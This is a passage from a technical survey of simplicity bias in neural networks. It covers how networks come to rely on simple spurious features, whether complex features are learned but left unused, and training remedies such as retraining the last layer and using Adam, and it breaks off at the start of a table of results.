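In most of the experiments so far, the simple feature predicted the label as well as the complex ones, so a network lost no accuracy on ordinary test data by ignoring the complex features. When a complex feature is more reliable, ignoring it causes avoidable errors. In some experiments networks still rely on the simple feature, while in others they switch to the complex one once they have enough data.

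### A simple feature with noise

Shah and colleagues built a dataset with one noisy linear coordinate and 49 7-slabs. In 90% of the examples, the linear coordinate separates the classes as before. In the other 10%, its value is random between −0.1 and 0.1, whatever the class. A threshold at zero labels half of these correctly by luck, so the linear coordinate predicts the label with 95% accuracy, compared with 100% for each 7-slab. The training set had 40,000 examples, enough for networks trained on the slabs alone to reach about 100% accuracy on test data.

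The researchers trained fully connected networks with one or two hidden layers of 100, 200 or 300 units. For each of these six designs, they tried 180 combinations of learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay, allowed up to 10 million updates, and kept the network with the best accuracy on separate validation data.

| Data | Accuracy across the six networks |
|---|---|
| Training | 98.4% to 99.9% |
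| Test | 94.0% to 94.9% |
| Test, with the linear coordinate randomised | 49.7% to 49.8% |

The networks relied on the linear coordinate and misclassified about 5% of the test examples, although using any one of the slabs would have prevented these errors. Shah and colleagues conclude that simplicity bias can hurt accuracy even when the test data come from the same source as the training data. They add that their search does not rule out that SGD could avoid the problem.

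Because of the noise, the linear coordinate alone classifies only about 95% of the training examples correctly, which leaves about 2,000 wrong. The training accuracy shows that the networks memorised most of these instead of learning a slab.

To fit the training data, at least some of these networks must have used the slab coordinates. The 4,000 noisy training examples change class about 2,000 times when sorted by the linear coordinate. A network with one hidden layer of 200 units can have at most 201 straight pieces along a single coordinate, yet one such network reached 99.8% accuracy on the training data. It must have distinguished individual examples by their values on other coordinates, without learning the rule those coordinates follow. "Invariant to the slabs" therefore describes these networks' behaviour on new examples better than their behaviour on the training set.

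Memorisation does not seem to be the only obstacle. When stronger weight decay prevented it, training and test accuracy both stayed at 95%, so the networks still did not switch to the slabs. But strong weight decay may also make slabs harder to learn, because a score that changes sign six times over a short range needs larger weights than one that changes sign once.

In another experiment, Shah and colleagues gave half of the examples a random value on the linear coordinate, which lowered its predictive accuracy to 75%. The networks still relied on that coordinate. However, the researchers had deliberately chosen a training set small enough for the networks to overfit.

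### Varying predictivity and availability separately

Hermann and colleagues varied how well a feature predicts the label independently of how easily a network can extract it. Each of their examples starts from two numbers, a shortcut feature and a core feature. Each number varies around +μ in one class and −μ in the other, so a larger μ makes the feature more predictive. They set the core feature's predictivity to 90%, which corresponds to a μ of 1.28, and varied the shortcut's from just above 50% to 90%.

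They then multiplied each number by an amplification factor and spread it across 100 inputs along its own random direction. A larger factor makes a feature more available without changing how well it predicts. Both features stay linear, so neither is simpler by Shah and colleagues' definition.

After training on 3,200 examples, each network classified a grid of 900 points. The reliance score mentioned earlier then amounts to

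reliance on the shortcut = |2A_s − 1| − |2A_c − 1|

where A_s is the share of points on which the network agrees with a rule that uses only the shortcut, and A_c is the share on which it agrees with a rule that uses only the core feature. If a network agrees with the shortcut rule on 90% of the points and with the core rule on 60%, its reliance is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

The shortcut bias is the model's reliance minus the statistically best classifier's reliance. If the two features are equally predictive, the best classifier weights them equally and has a reliance of 0, so the bias in this example is 0.6.

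With enough amplification, eight-layer networks relied more on the more available feature even when it predicted less well than the other. Deeper networks had a stronger bias. Linear networks had relatively little bias, but a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it. Hermann and colleagues also kept the amplification equal and passed the core feature through several random nonlinear layers, which a network had to undo to recover the feature. This also increased reliance on the shortcut, and it is closer than amplification to what Shah and colleagues mean by complexity.

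The researchers support these results with a proof about very wide networks with one hidden layer. A linear network is equally sensitive to both features, whatever their amplification. A ReLU network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product

amplification × μ

A shortcut with a predictivity of 85% has a μ of about 1.04, compared with 1.28 for the core feature. The shortcut therefore has the larger product of μ and amplification once it is amplified at least 1.24 times as much as the core feature. The proof approximates the network's kernel and assumes that examples vary little within each class. It predicts which feature the network favours, but not by how much.

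Networks showed similar preferences on images. When a ResNet-18 classified pictures of a circle and a square, each with a colour that indicated the label, it favoured the larger shape even when the smaller one was more predictive. On images from Waterbirds, the researchers kept the bird's predictivity at 99% and made the background more predictive. Accuracy on images with a mismatched background fell much more than the best classifier's would have. The networks relied more on the bird when the researchers enlarged it, removed patches of the background or turned the background grey.

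These networks relied too much on the more available feature, but they did not necessarily ignore the other one. The experiments kept the amount of training data constant within each comparison, so they cannot show whether more data would correct this overreliance.

### Why the amount of data could matter

Marty and colleagues predict that it would. As explained earlier, their theory adds the bits needed to describe a rule to the bits needed to record the labels with its help. Some of the label bits are unavoidable because the labels themselves may be noisy. This part is the same for every rule, so only the excess matters when comparing rules:

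total cost = bits for the model + N × excess bits per label

where N is the number of training examples. The first term stays the same as the dataset grows, while the second grows in proportion to N. A small dataset therefore favours a short rule, and a large one favours an accurate rule.

Suppose that a simple rule takes 200 bits to describe and is right 90% of the time, while a complex rule takes 1,000 bits and is always right. (These numbers are invented.) Recording the labels with a rule that is right 90% of the time takes

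−0.9 × log₂(0.9) − 0.1 × log₂(0.1) ≈ 0.47 bits per label

The complex rule needs none. A third option is to use no rule and store every label separately, at one bit each.

| Training examples | No rule | Simple rule | Complex rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | **100** | 247 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | **669** | 1,000 |
| 1,706 | 1,706 | **1,000** | **1,000** |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 4,890 | **1,000** |

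Storing the labels gives the shortest total description up to about 377 examples, the simple rule does from there to about 1,706, and the complex rule does after that. The second switching point is the difference between the two rules' description lengths divided by the difference in their excess bits per example, or 800 / 0.469. If the simple rule were right 99% of the time, the switch to the complex rule would come at about 9,900 examples. If the simple rule were always right, as in the original domino images, the switch would never happen.

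This also explains why Marty and colleagues call simplicity bias double-edged. With little data, a rule built on complex cues from the training environment is too long to be worth using, but with more data it can give the shortest total description.

### Predicting the switch on coloured digits

To test the theory, the researchers had to measure how many bits each rule takes. They trained networks on data where only one feature was informative, using training sets of increasing size, and added up each network's excess loss, meaning how much worse it predicted new labels than the final network did. By this measure, a rule is simple if a network learns it from few examples. If the excess loss were 1 bit per example for the first 500 examples, 0.5 bits for the next 500 and zero after that, the rule would take 750 bits.

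This procedure largely avoids the circularity discussed in the previous section because the researchers measured each feature alone before predicting which one a network would use when several were present.

The task was to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9. In one version, the shape of the digit always gave the right label, while its colour agreed with the label in 75% of images. The theory predicted that networks would use colour when they had little data and shape when they had more.

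In a second version, the researchers flipped 15% of the labels, so that shape could be right at most 85% of the time. The images were split equally between two environments, in which the colours had different meanings. Each environment had its own 50 patterns of black and white pixels, one of which appeared in a column at the edge of each image. A network that memorised all 100 patterns could work out what the colour meant and predict every label. The theory predicted that the network would switch from using shape to using the memorised patterns.

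The researchers trained networks with two hidden layers of 256 units on datasets of different sizes. They located the switching point by shuffling each feature in turn and finding the dataset size at which one feature began to matter more than the other. Networks switched in both versions. The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976 across variations in how predictive the features were and in the number of patterns.

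This is strong evidence that the amount of data affects which feature a network uses, at least for small networks and simple images, but weaker evidence that networks literally compress their data. A rule's measured complexity depends on how many examples the same kind of network needs to learn it, so the result may mainly show that how fast a network learns each feature on its own predicts which one it uses when both are available.

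The theory also predicts an abrupt switch, but the networks changed gradually and used both features for a while. Marty and colleagues attribute this discrepancy to their candidate rules, each of which uses a separate feature. They acknowledge that real tasks often have several partly predictive features that interact.

### How a shortcut slows the learning of a better feature

*Complexity Matters* (Qiu, Kuang and Goel, 2024) tracks this competition during training. The inputs are strings of +1s and −1s. A core feature, computed from one group of coordinates, always matches the label. A spurious feature, computed from another group, matches the label in a fraction q of examples.

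In some experiments, both features were parities, which multiply all the coordinates in a group. In others, both were staircases, which depend on sums such as x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, so a network can learn them one term at a time. Both kinds of feature are harder to learn when they use more coordinates.

The researchers gave networks with 100 hidden units a continuous supply of new examples and recorded how long they took to learn the core feature. Simpler spurious features generally caused longer delays, but even one nearly as complex as the core feature slowed learning considerably. Training time changed little as the share q rose to about 0.8, then increased sharply. The networks eventually learned the core feature perfectly, even at a q of 0.99.

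Part of this delay follows from the gradient weights described earlier. Suppose that a network has learned only the spurious feature and has adjusted its confidence to match the feature's reliability. Examples that agree with the feature then have a gradient weight of 1 − q, and exceptions have a weight of q. The average weight is

q × (1 − q) + (1 − q) × q = 2q(1 − q)

Without a useful spurious feature, the weight would be 0.5, so the spurious feature reduces the core feature's gradient to 4q(1 − q) times what it would otherwise be.

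| Share of examples in which the features agree | Remaining gradient for the core feature |
|---|---|
| 50% | 100% |
| 80% | 64% |
| 90% | 36% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 99% | 4% |
| 100% | 0% |

In the last row, both features predict perfectly. In the other rows, the gradient is smaller but not zero, which is consistent with the network learning the core feature slowly rather than not at all. The formula assumes the network has fully learned the spurious feature and has not begun to learn the core one, so it describes the start of the delay, not its total length.

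With a limited dataset, slower learning led to worse final results. When Qiu and colleagues trained networks on a fixed set of 20,000 parity examples, many runs ended with the network making little use of the core feature. They also trained networks on domino images, which paired a truck or automobile that determined the label with a simpler picture that agreed with the label 95% of the time. Final accuracy suffered less when the simpler pictures were hard to tell apart, such as 7 and 9 or a dress and a coat, than when they were the digits 0 and 1.

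When these networks switched to the core feature, they learned it and relied on it more, but did not erase the spurious one. Separate groups of hidden units represented the two features, and when q was high, the units for the spurious feature kept their weights.

### When using the worse feature improves accuracy

A network may also rely on a less predictive feature because of a penalty on large weights. In *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, Bombari and Mondelli (2025) analysed linear models trained on data where the label depends only on a core feature, but a spurious feature is correlated with that core feature. They replaced the core feature with that of an unrelated example and measured how strongly the model's output still varied with the original label.

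Without a penalty, and with more examples than input dimensions, the model does not rely on the spurious feature on average. A ridge penalty adds λ times the sum of the squared weights to the loss. Two moderate weights have a smaller sum of squares than one large weight, so the penalized model shifts part of its reliance to the spurious feature.

This can be seen with just two inputs. Suppose that the label equals the core input, both inputs have a variance of 1, their correlation is 0.9, and data are unlimited. The best weights are then:

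| Penalty λ | Weight on core input | Weight on spurious input |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.73 | 0.23 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

As the penalty grows, the weight on the spurious input first rises, then falls as both weights shrink towards zero. Bombari and Mondelli prove that, with enough data and under certain conditions on the inputs, reliance on the spurious feature is positive and still rising at the penalty that gives the lowest test error. Tuning the penalty for ordinary test accuracy can therefore increase a model's reliance on a feature that will fail on other kinds of data.

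Researchers describe a spurious feature as simple if most of its variation lies along a few directions, and their bounds allow models to rely more on such features. When they made the backgrounds of boat and truck photographs less simple in this sense, models relied less on the backgrounds.

The researchers also studied models with a very wide layer of random, untrained nonlinear units. These models behave like a linear model with a penalty, even when no penalty is explicitly added. The strength of this implicit penalty is proportional to the number of input dimensions divided by the number of examples, so more data should weaken it, which fits the direction of Marty and colleagues' results. However, this mechanism spreads reliance across correlated features, so it does not explain why a network would use only one.

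### Why some networks switched and others did not

The networks trained on noisy linear data had 40,000 examples and did not switch, while those trained on coloured digits switched. No experiment compares the two tasks directly, so the explanations below are inferences.

The noisy linear dataset may be too small for a network to learn the slabs. Once the network has learned the linear coordinate, the gradient weights of the clean examples fall towards zero. Only the 4,000 noisy examples keep substantial weight, so the network must effectively learn the slabs from a tenth of the data. Shah and colleagues showed that 40,000 examples are enough to learn the slabs alone, but they do not report whether 4,000 are. In an easier dataset, with 20 coordinates and wider gaps between the 7-slab intervals, they used 6,000.

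The description-length theory gives the same number. The linear coordinate leaves one bit of uncertainty about each noisy label, which averages 0.1 bits per example and totals 4,000 bits over the training set. An ideal compressor would switch to a slab rule if describing it took fewer than 4,000 extra bits. Writing the rule out in full should take far fewer extra bits, because it needs only five more thresholds than the linear rule. The difference could well exceed 4,000 bits if description length is measured by how many examples a network needs to learn the rule, as in Marty and colleagues' experiment. Only this second measure could be consistent with the failure to switch.

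The shortcut was much less reliable on the coloured digits, where a colour that agrees with the label 75% of the time leaves 0.81 bits of uncertainty per label, about eight times as much as the noisy linear coordinate. But reliability cannot be the whole explanation, because Shah and colleagues' networks also kept relying on a linear coordinate that was right only 75% of the time, although that experiment used less data.

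Digits may also be easier to learn in stages. A network that recognises only a few rough strokes can already do better than chance, and each improvement lowers the loss further. A slab has no linear correlation with the label, so it offers few such early gains.

Finally, memorising the exceptions removes the errors that would otherwise push a network towards the better feature. Shah and colleagues allowed up to 10 million updates, which gave their networks plenty of time to memorise. Marty and colleagues stopped training when three passes through the data brought no real progress. A larger dataset should also make networks less likely to memorise, because the number of exceptions grows with the data while the slab rule stays the same.

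Training on 400,000 examples of the noisy linear data would help test these explanations. That set would include 40,000 noisy examples, which was enough for networks to learn the slabs on their own. If a shortage of data is the main reason networks ignore the slabs, they should then begin to use them. But Gong and Fu found that larger training sets helped less than rebalancing the data's clusters, which suggests that more data alone may not be enough.

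## Is the complex feature never learned, or learned and not used?

If replacing the photographs with random ones does not change a network's outputs, the network may never have learned to recognise trucks, or its inner layers may recognise them while its output layer gives that information no weight. The randomisation test cannot distinguish these cases. The difference matters because new output weights would be enough to repair only the second kind of network.

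Kirichenko and colleagues could often decode the complex feature from networks that ignored it, which suggests that the networks had learned the feature but not used it. This is the main qualification of the 2020 finding, although the evidence is weakest for the original pairing of digits and photographs.

### Decoding the ignored half

The researchers trained a ResNet-20, a small image classifier, from random weights on three kinds of domino image. Each image had a 0 or 1 on top, and below it either a second digit (7 or 9), a piece of clothing (coat or dress) or a photograph (car or truck). The bottom half always matched the label, while the top half matched it in 95%, 99% or 100% of the training images. In the test images, all four combinations of top and bottom were equally common.

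When the agreement was 100%, worst-group accuracy was 0% for all three kinds of domino. Extreme simplicity bias predicts this result, because a network that uses only the top half misclassifies every image whose halves disagree.

The researchers then trained a linear classifier to decode the label from the activations just before the output layer, using separate images whose top halves no longer helped predict the label. For networks trained with 95% or 99% agreement, this classifier was almost as accurate as a network trained on the bottom halves alone, even when the bottom halves were photographs. For networks trained with 100% agreement, it still did well on the digits and clothing but poorly on the photographs.

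The networks trained with 95% or 99% agreement also used the bottom half to some extent in their own predictions. One exception per hundred images was therefore enough for a network to learn the complex feature, which fits the earlier argument that exceptions keep a large gradient weight.

### What a decoder could find anyway

A feature can be decoded from a network that was never trained, like the AlexNet mentioned earlier, so successful decoding does not prove that a network learned the feature from its training data. Hermann and Lampinen also tested an untrained AlexNet on pictures of a large letter built from small copies of a different letter. A linear classifier could identify either letter with more than 60% accuracy, compared with 4.3% for guessing. An untrained network's random filters preserve much of an image, and a linear classifier can use what they preserve.

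Kirichenko and colleagues checked for something similar by training networks on the top halves alone. These networks had never seen the bottom halves, yet a new output layer could often read them:

| Bottom half | Decoded from a network trained on top halves alone | Decoded from a network trained on complete dominoes with 100% agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 7 or 9 | 92.5% | 99% |
| Coat or dress | 92.1% | About the same |
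| Car or truck | 61.4% | About the same |

Only the 7s and 9s provide clear evidence that a network learned a feature but didn't use it. Coats and dresses were easy to decode, but filters learned from 0s and 1s could distinguish them just as well.

For cars and trucks, the decoded accuracy was no better than the 68.9% that Shah and colleagues' linear model achieved from the photographs' pixels. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different training sets and Kirichenko and colleagues generally report worst-group accuracy. Still, it suggests that networks trained on the original dominoes had learned little about the photographs.

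*Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (Du, 2023) shows more precisely what such a network learns. Du's dominoes had four labels: automobile, truck, cat and dog. One digit always appeared with an automobile or a cat, and the other with a truck or a dog. The digit therefore narrowed the label to two options, and the network needed the photograph to choose between them.

When Du combined digits and photographs freely at test time, accuracy fell to 49.2%. When a dog appeared below the digit that had always accompanied automobiles and cats during training, the network labeled it "cat" about 99% of the time. It still distinguished vehicles from animals in 96.8% of images.

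Retraining the output layer raised accuracy to 68.1%, compared with 87.8% for a network trained on photographs alone. Both networks almost always chose the right broad category. Within that category, the retrained network picked the right label about 70% of the time and the other network about 89%. Guessing would give 50%. So the original network had learned to tell the broad categories apart, which the digit did not reveal, but had learned much less about the difference between labels within a category, which the digit did reveal. Du suggests that the missing information may have been lost in the intermediate layers, but the network may instead never have extracted it.

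### Retraining the last layer

Where the core feature is decodable, the decoder can simply replace the original output layer. Kirichenko and colleagues call this method deep feature reweighting:

1. Train a network in the usual way.
2. Discard its output layer and freeze everything else.
3. Train a new output layer on a small dataset in which the spurious feature does not predict the label.

The third step requires knowing the spurious feature in advance. For Waterbirds, someone has to record both the bird and the background for each image in the small dataset. The researchers then keep every image from the rarest combination of bird and background, and the same number from each of the other combinations. They penalise the absolute size of the weights, which tends to remove irrelevant features from the new layer. They repeat the training on ten random selections of images and average the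 weights.

This raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA. Group DRO, which trains the whole network with extra weight on the group it performs worst on, reached 91.4% and 88.9%, but it requires a group label for every training image.

The small dataset is enough to reweight existing features but not to learn new ones. When the researchers retrained all layers from scratch on the small Waterbirds set, worst-group accuracy was only 35.6%.

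Retraining the last layer does not remove the spurious feature from the network. *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (2024) notes that the feature remains as decodable as before and only its contribution to the output changes. In Qiu and colleagues' experiments, retraining on balanced data reduced the weights on the hidden units that represented the spurious feature.

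This approach works less well when a single activation carries information about both features. In *Deep Attention Reweighting*, Chew and Wang (2026) trained a ResNet-18 from random weights on dominoes with 95% agreement. Its last convolutional layer produces feature maps, which are grids of numbers that record where in the image a filter responds. Most maps responded to both the digit and the photograph, but at different positions. The network then averages each map into a single number, which mixes the two responses. If the output layer reduces the weight on this number, it loses information about the photograph as well as the digit.

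Chew and Wang replaced the plain average with an attention module that learns which positions to weight more heavily. They measured reliance on each half of the image by swapping one half at a time and recording how much the output changed. The middle column of the table gives the photograph's share of the total change, and the last column gives accuracy on images whose halves disagree.

| Method | Photograph's share of the effect on the output | Accuracy when the halves disagree |
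|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 69.9% | 67.5% |
| New output layer | 81.6% | 75.6% |
| New output layer and attention module | 95.2% | 79.0% |

Decoding from the averaged activations can therefore underestimate what a network has learned. The first row also shows that this network was far from extreme simplicity bias. When 5% of the training images were exceptions, its output already depended more on the photograph than on the digit. On coloured digits, where shape and colour occupy the same pixels, the attention module performed about as well as a new output layer alone.

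### Waterbirds and the role of pretraining

A result on Waterbirds seems to show that networks can learn a core feature even when the background predicts every training label. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network after removing every image in which the bird and background did not match. Its worst-group accuracy was only 38.4% on ordinary test images, but rose to 94.6% when they replaced the backgrounds in the test images with plain grey. A network trained on grey backgrounds from the start did almost the same, at 95.5%.

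This network used the bird, but the background often outweighed it. The researchers found that the network's score for an image was roughly the score for the bird alone plus the score for the background alone. If a water bird contributes +2 and a forest −3, for example, the total of −1 gives the wrong answer, but removing the forest leaves +2, which gives the right one. In a network with extreme simplicity bias, the bird would have contributed nothing to the score.

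The result also provides little evidence about simplicity, because neither feature seems to be much easier for the network than the other. When the researchers reversed the task and trained a network to name the background, the bird became the spurious feature. Worst-group accuracy was 36.1% with the bird and 92.7% without it.

More importantly, the network had not started from random weights. It had first learned to classify ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, so it could probably recognise many features of birds before it saw Waterbirds. The researchers tested the effect of this pretraining on the full datasets, which include exceptions. In each case, they retrained the output layer on balanced data:

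| Features below the new output layer | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained on ImageNet, then trained on the task | 92.9% | 88.3% |
| Pretrained on ImageNet only | 88.7% | 73.1% |
| Trained on the task only | 53.9% | 85.0% |

On Waterbirds, pretraining alone provided most of the information the output layer needed. Training on the task alone did not, partly because Waterbirds has only about 4,800 training images. On CelebA, which is much larger, the network learned most of the relevant information from the task itself.

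*Freeze then Train* (Ye, Zou and Zhang, 2022) compared a pretrained network before and after it trained on a task. Training on Waterbirds improved the worst-group accuracy of a retrained output layer by only 1.8 percentage points. When the researchers made 10% of the bird labels wrong, training lowered this accuracy by 5.5 points, so the network had lost useful features that it started with.

They explain this with a linear model in which both features are noisy. To predict the training labels as well as possible, the model should give the core feature a share of the weight equal to

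α = (noise in the spurious feature) / (noise in the core feature + noise in the spurious feature)

where noise means variance. If the spurious feature has four times as much noise, the core feature gets 80% of the weight. If the spurious feature has no noise and the core feature has some, the core feature gets none. In the original dominoes neither feature has any noise, so the formula becomes zero divided by zero and gives no reason to prefer either one.

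On dominoes with various amounts of noise, further training of a pretrained network produced a gain of up to 6.7 points when the photographs were more reliable than the digits, and a loss of up to 12 points when the digits were more reliable. Pretraining can therefore supply a complex feature, but further training can weaken it.

### Copies of the simple feature

A network that has learned both features may still give much more weight to the simple one. In *Learning an Invertible Output Mapping Can Mitigate Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Addepalli, Nasery and colleagues propose the feature replication hypothesis to explain this. They suggest that many units in the last hidden layer carry copies of the simple feature, while few carry the complex one. An output layer that maximises the margin over these units then gives the simple feature too much weight.

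Suppose that nine units measure an animal's colour and one measures its shape. In every training example, both features point to the right class with a strength of at least 0.5, and in some examples both are exactly 0.5. The maximum-margin classifier is the one with the smallest sum of squared weights that gives every example a signed score of at least 1. The ten weights must therefore add up to 2, and the cheapest way to achieve this is to make them equal:

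| Weights | Total for colour | Total for shape | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 on each of the ten units | 1.8 | 0.2 | 0.40 |
| 1/9 on each colour unit, 1 on the shape unit | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.11 |

A white bear might have a colour of +0.8 and a shape of −0.9. The first classifier gives it a score of 1.8 × 0.8 − 0.2 × 0.9 = +1.26 and classifies it as a swan. The second gives it 0.8 − 0.9 = −0.1 and correctly classifies it as a bear.

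The first classifier has a larger margin than the second in the space of the ten hidden units, but a smaller one on a plot of colour against shape (0.55 compared with 0.71). A large margin in the hidden layer therefore does not guarantee a large one in the input space.

The hypothesis predicts a strong preference for the simple feature, but not complete reliance on it. With d copies of colour, the weight on shape is 2/(d + 1), which shrinks as d grows but never reaches zero. Randomising the shapes would still shift the example classifier's scores slightly, so it would fail Shah and colleagues' strictest test of invariance.

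Addepalli and colleagues looked for copies of the colour and shape features in a small convolutional network trained to distinguish 1s from 5s. The backgrounds were mostly red for one digit and mostly green for the other. They counted a unit as a copy of a feature if its activation had a correlation above 0.9 with that feature. Of the 32 units in the last hidden layer, 26 represented colour and four represented shape. Accuracy was 99.9% on ordinary test images but 59.1% when the colours were random.

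Their remedy, the feature reconstruction regulariser, adds a second small network that tries to reconstruct the hidden activations from the class scores:

loss = classification loss + λ × (difference between the activations and their reconstruction)

If the scores ignore shape, the second network cannot reconstruct the shape unit from them, so the loss stays high. Extra copies of colour do not change this when the penalty depends only on the worst-reconstructed unit. For the simple example, the researchers prove that the best solution gives all the copies of colour together the same weight as the single shape unit.

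The researchers tested the method on the ten-label dominoes described earlier. They used a separate ResNet-18 for each half and a shared output layer that combined the two networks' activations. To measure accuracy from the photographs alone, they replaced the activations from the digit network with their average.

| Training | Accuracy from photographs alone |
|---|---|
| Standard | 51.9% |
| Output layer retrained as usual | 52.7% |
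| Output layer retrained with the regulariser | 59.1% |
| Both ResNets then retrained with the regulariser | 68.1% |
| Standard ResNets, output layer retrained with random digits | 65.1% |
| Whole network trained with random digits from the start | 88.5% |

The difference between 51.9% and 65.1% comes from information that the network had learned but did not use well. The larger difference between 65.1% and 88.5% comes from information it had not learned in an easily decodable form. The same network therefore has both problems.

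The regulariser reduced both without balanced data or knowledge of which feature was spurious. In the last stage, the researchers kept the output layer fixed, because if every layer could change, the network might satisfy the penalty by producing only copies of the digit, which are easy to reconstruct. On DomainBed, a collection of benchmarks that test classifiers on images from new sources, the full method raised average accuracy from 63.3% to 66.8%.

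These dominoes are a milder test than the original ones. Guessing would give 10% accuracy, so the standard network already made considerable use of the photographs when the digits were uninformative. Having a separate ResNet for each half may also have helped the network learn from the photographs, because the filters that processed them did not also process the digits. With a single ResNet-18, Tsoy and Konstantinov could decode the photographs with only about 45% accuracy.

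### Strong and suppressed features

Simple features can dominate a network's activations even when the network must also use complex ones. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained networks to output two unrelated features separately. The easy feature was the value of one binary input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The networks learned both perfectly.

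The researchers then measured how much of the variation in the last hidden layer each feature explained. The easy feature explained far more, and its contribution kept growing long after the network had mastered it, especially while the network was learning the hard feature. When the researchers plotted the activations along the two directions with the most variation, they saw two clusters that depended only on the easy feature. Someone who saw only this plot might conclude that the network had never learned the hard feature.

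This fits the feature replication hypothesis, since nine copies of colour and one of shape would give colour 90% of the total variation if all units varied equally. But it also shows that a weakly represented feature can fully determine an output, so how strongly a network represents a feature is a poor measure of how much it relies on that feature.

Part of the imbalance came from the order of learning. When Lampinen and colleagues taught a network the hard feature first, the imbalance shrank, but it disappeared only when they also counted every pattern of the four inputs as part of the hard feature. They counted these patterns because a network can compute such a feature in several ways. They add that some combinations of architecture, optimiser and task weaken or reverse the bias.

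When two features predict the same label, a network needs only one of them, and training can make the other harder to decode than it was at the start. Hermann and Lampinen trained networks on pictures of objects in which colour and shape, or shape and texture, always indicated the same label. After training, colour was always much easier to decode than shape, and shape was always much easier to decode than texture. The order was the same when a linear classifier decoded the features from untrained networks.

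When two features each predicted the label perfectly, the one AlexNet relied on less was sometimes harder to decode after training than before. This happened to shape when it was paired with colour, and to texture when it was paired with shape. Training had suppressed these features. Some information about them remained, but it could have come from the random starting weights.

Hermann and Lampinen also tested a feature that a network has to construct. Their inputs were strings of 32 binary values. The first half contained an easy feature that a linear classifier could read, and the second half contained a hard feature based on XOR. The hard feature agreed with the label 90% of the time, and they varied how often the easy one did. When the easy feature agreed only 80% of the time, a network with several hidden layers already relied on it more than on the hard one.

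Decoders could reliably recover the hard feature only from networks that used it. Nonlinear decoders did not do much better than linear ones, so the feature was not simply present in a form that a linear classifier would miss. Decoders could still recover single input values from the same half of the string with about 80% accuracy, so the networks had kept much of the raw information without combining it into the feature.

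## Which training choices weaken or strengthen the bias?

When a network has not learned to represent the complex feature, as with Hermann and Lampinen's XOR feature, the training has to change because a new output layer is not enough. The easiest changes are to settings that anyone training a network has to choose anyway, such as the optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes), the learning rate and the starting weights.

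### Settings that made no difference

Shah and colleagues tried several training settings on their synthetic data, mostly on LMS-7, which has one linear coordinate and 7-slab coordinates for the rest. Every coordinate predicted the label perfectly. They trained networks with 100 units per hidden layer and then randomised the simplest coordinate. An AUC clearly above 0.5 after this change would have meant that a network also used the complex coordinates.

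| Setting | Variants | AUC with the simplest coordinate randomised |
|---|---|---|
| Optimiser | SGD, Adam, RMSProp | 0.495 to 0.502 |
| Activation function | ReLU, leaky ReLU, PReLU, tanh | 0.495 to 0.502 |
| Dropout (switching off random units during training) | 0%, 5%, 10% | 0.50 |
| Weight decay | Two strengths, the higher 0.01 | 0.50 |
| Random starting weights | Two standard schemes, scaled by 0.1 to 10 | 0.49 to 0.51 |

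The researchers combined every optimiser with every activation function, on both LMS-7 and MS-(5,7), and none of the 24 combinations helped.

This agrees with the earlier results on Pezeshki and colleagues' crescents, where weight decay and dropout also did not help, although spectral decoupling did help on other data. But Shah and colleagues' tests covered only small fully connected networks and mild dropout.

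Starting from the slab-trained network described earlier did weaken the bias. Shah and colleagues also started training from blends of its weights and random weights. When the slab-trained weights made up less than half of the blend, the network ended up relying only on the linear coordinate. With a larger share, it still used the slabs, though much less than before.

Pretraining on other data might help in a similar way. But this experiment needed a training set without the simple feature, and making one requires knowing which feature to remove.

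### How Adam's updates differ from SGD's

SGD changes each weight in proportion to its gradient g. Adam, the usual choice for language models, rescales the change separately for each weight:

SGD: change = −η × g

Adam: change = −η × m / √v

m is a running average of the weight's recent gradients, and v is a running average of their squares. On the first step, m equals g and v equals g², so the weight moves by η no matter how small its gradient is. Later steps stay close to η if the gradient remains steady, and shrink if it keeps changing sign.

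In the linear-slab-noise example, the first SGD step changed the linear weight about 250 times as much as the slab weight. Adam's first step would change both by the same amount, which would remove the linear feature's head start. But it would also change the weights on pure noise by that amount, so equal steps don't always help.

Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Rich and the Simple*, proved that this difference can change which features a network uses. Their data have one cluster of negative examples on the left and two clusters of positive examples on the right, one above the other. The horizontal coordinate x₁ alone separates most examples, but the best boundary bends, so it also depends on the vertical coordinate x₂.

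For a network with one hidden layer, they proved that gradient descent with infinitely small steps turns every unit towards x₁, giving a straight boundary at x₁ = 0. They also analysed a version of Adam without running averages, which moves every weight by the same amount at each step. With many units, this version learns the bent boundary

3x₁ + |x₂| = 0

The proof uses a loss under which every example keeps its full influence throughout training, so it covers only the head start, not gradient starvation.

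In simulations with a finite dataset and an ordinary loss, Adam also produced a more bent decision boundary than gradient descent did. The gain in test accuracy was small (0.3 to 0.6 percentage points in two of the main comparisons) because the straight boundary already classified most examples correctly. Adam's boundary bent less when each update used a random batch of 50 examples instead of the whole dataset.

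### Adam and SGD on images

Vasudeva and colleagues next trained a network with one hidden layer on MNIST digits with a coloured two-by-two-pixel patch in the corner. The patch was always red for zeros and green for ones and twos. The researchers swapped the colours in the test images, so a network that used only the patch would have got every image wrong.

Accuracy on these images was 86% with Adam and 66.6% with SGD, so Adam clearly reduced reliance on the patch. But the network trained with SGD also used the digits much of the time, so it preferred the patch without showing extreme simplicity bias.

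The researchers also compared both networks with a linear model. The network trained with SGD gave the same answer as the linear model on 95.5% of the test images, and the one trained with Adam on 84%. This suggests that Adam led to a more complex boundary, but it does not show which feature each network used. Judging by the figures, the linear model got about 70% of the images right, so it must have used the digits too.

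In the experiment on domino images, the photograph always matched the label, while the digit matched it in 95% or 99% of training images. The table gives worst-group accuracy for ResNet-18 networks, averaged over five runs.

| Digit matches label | Optimiser | Ordinary images | Digits blacked out | Output layer retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
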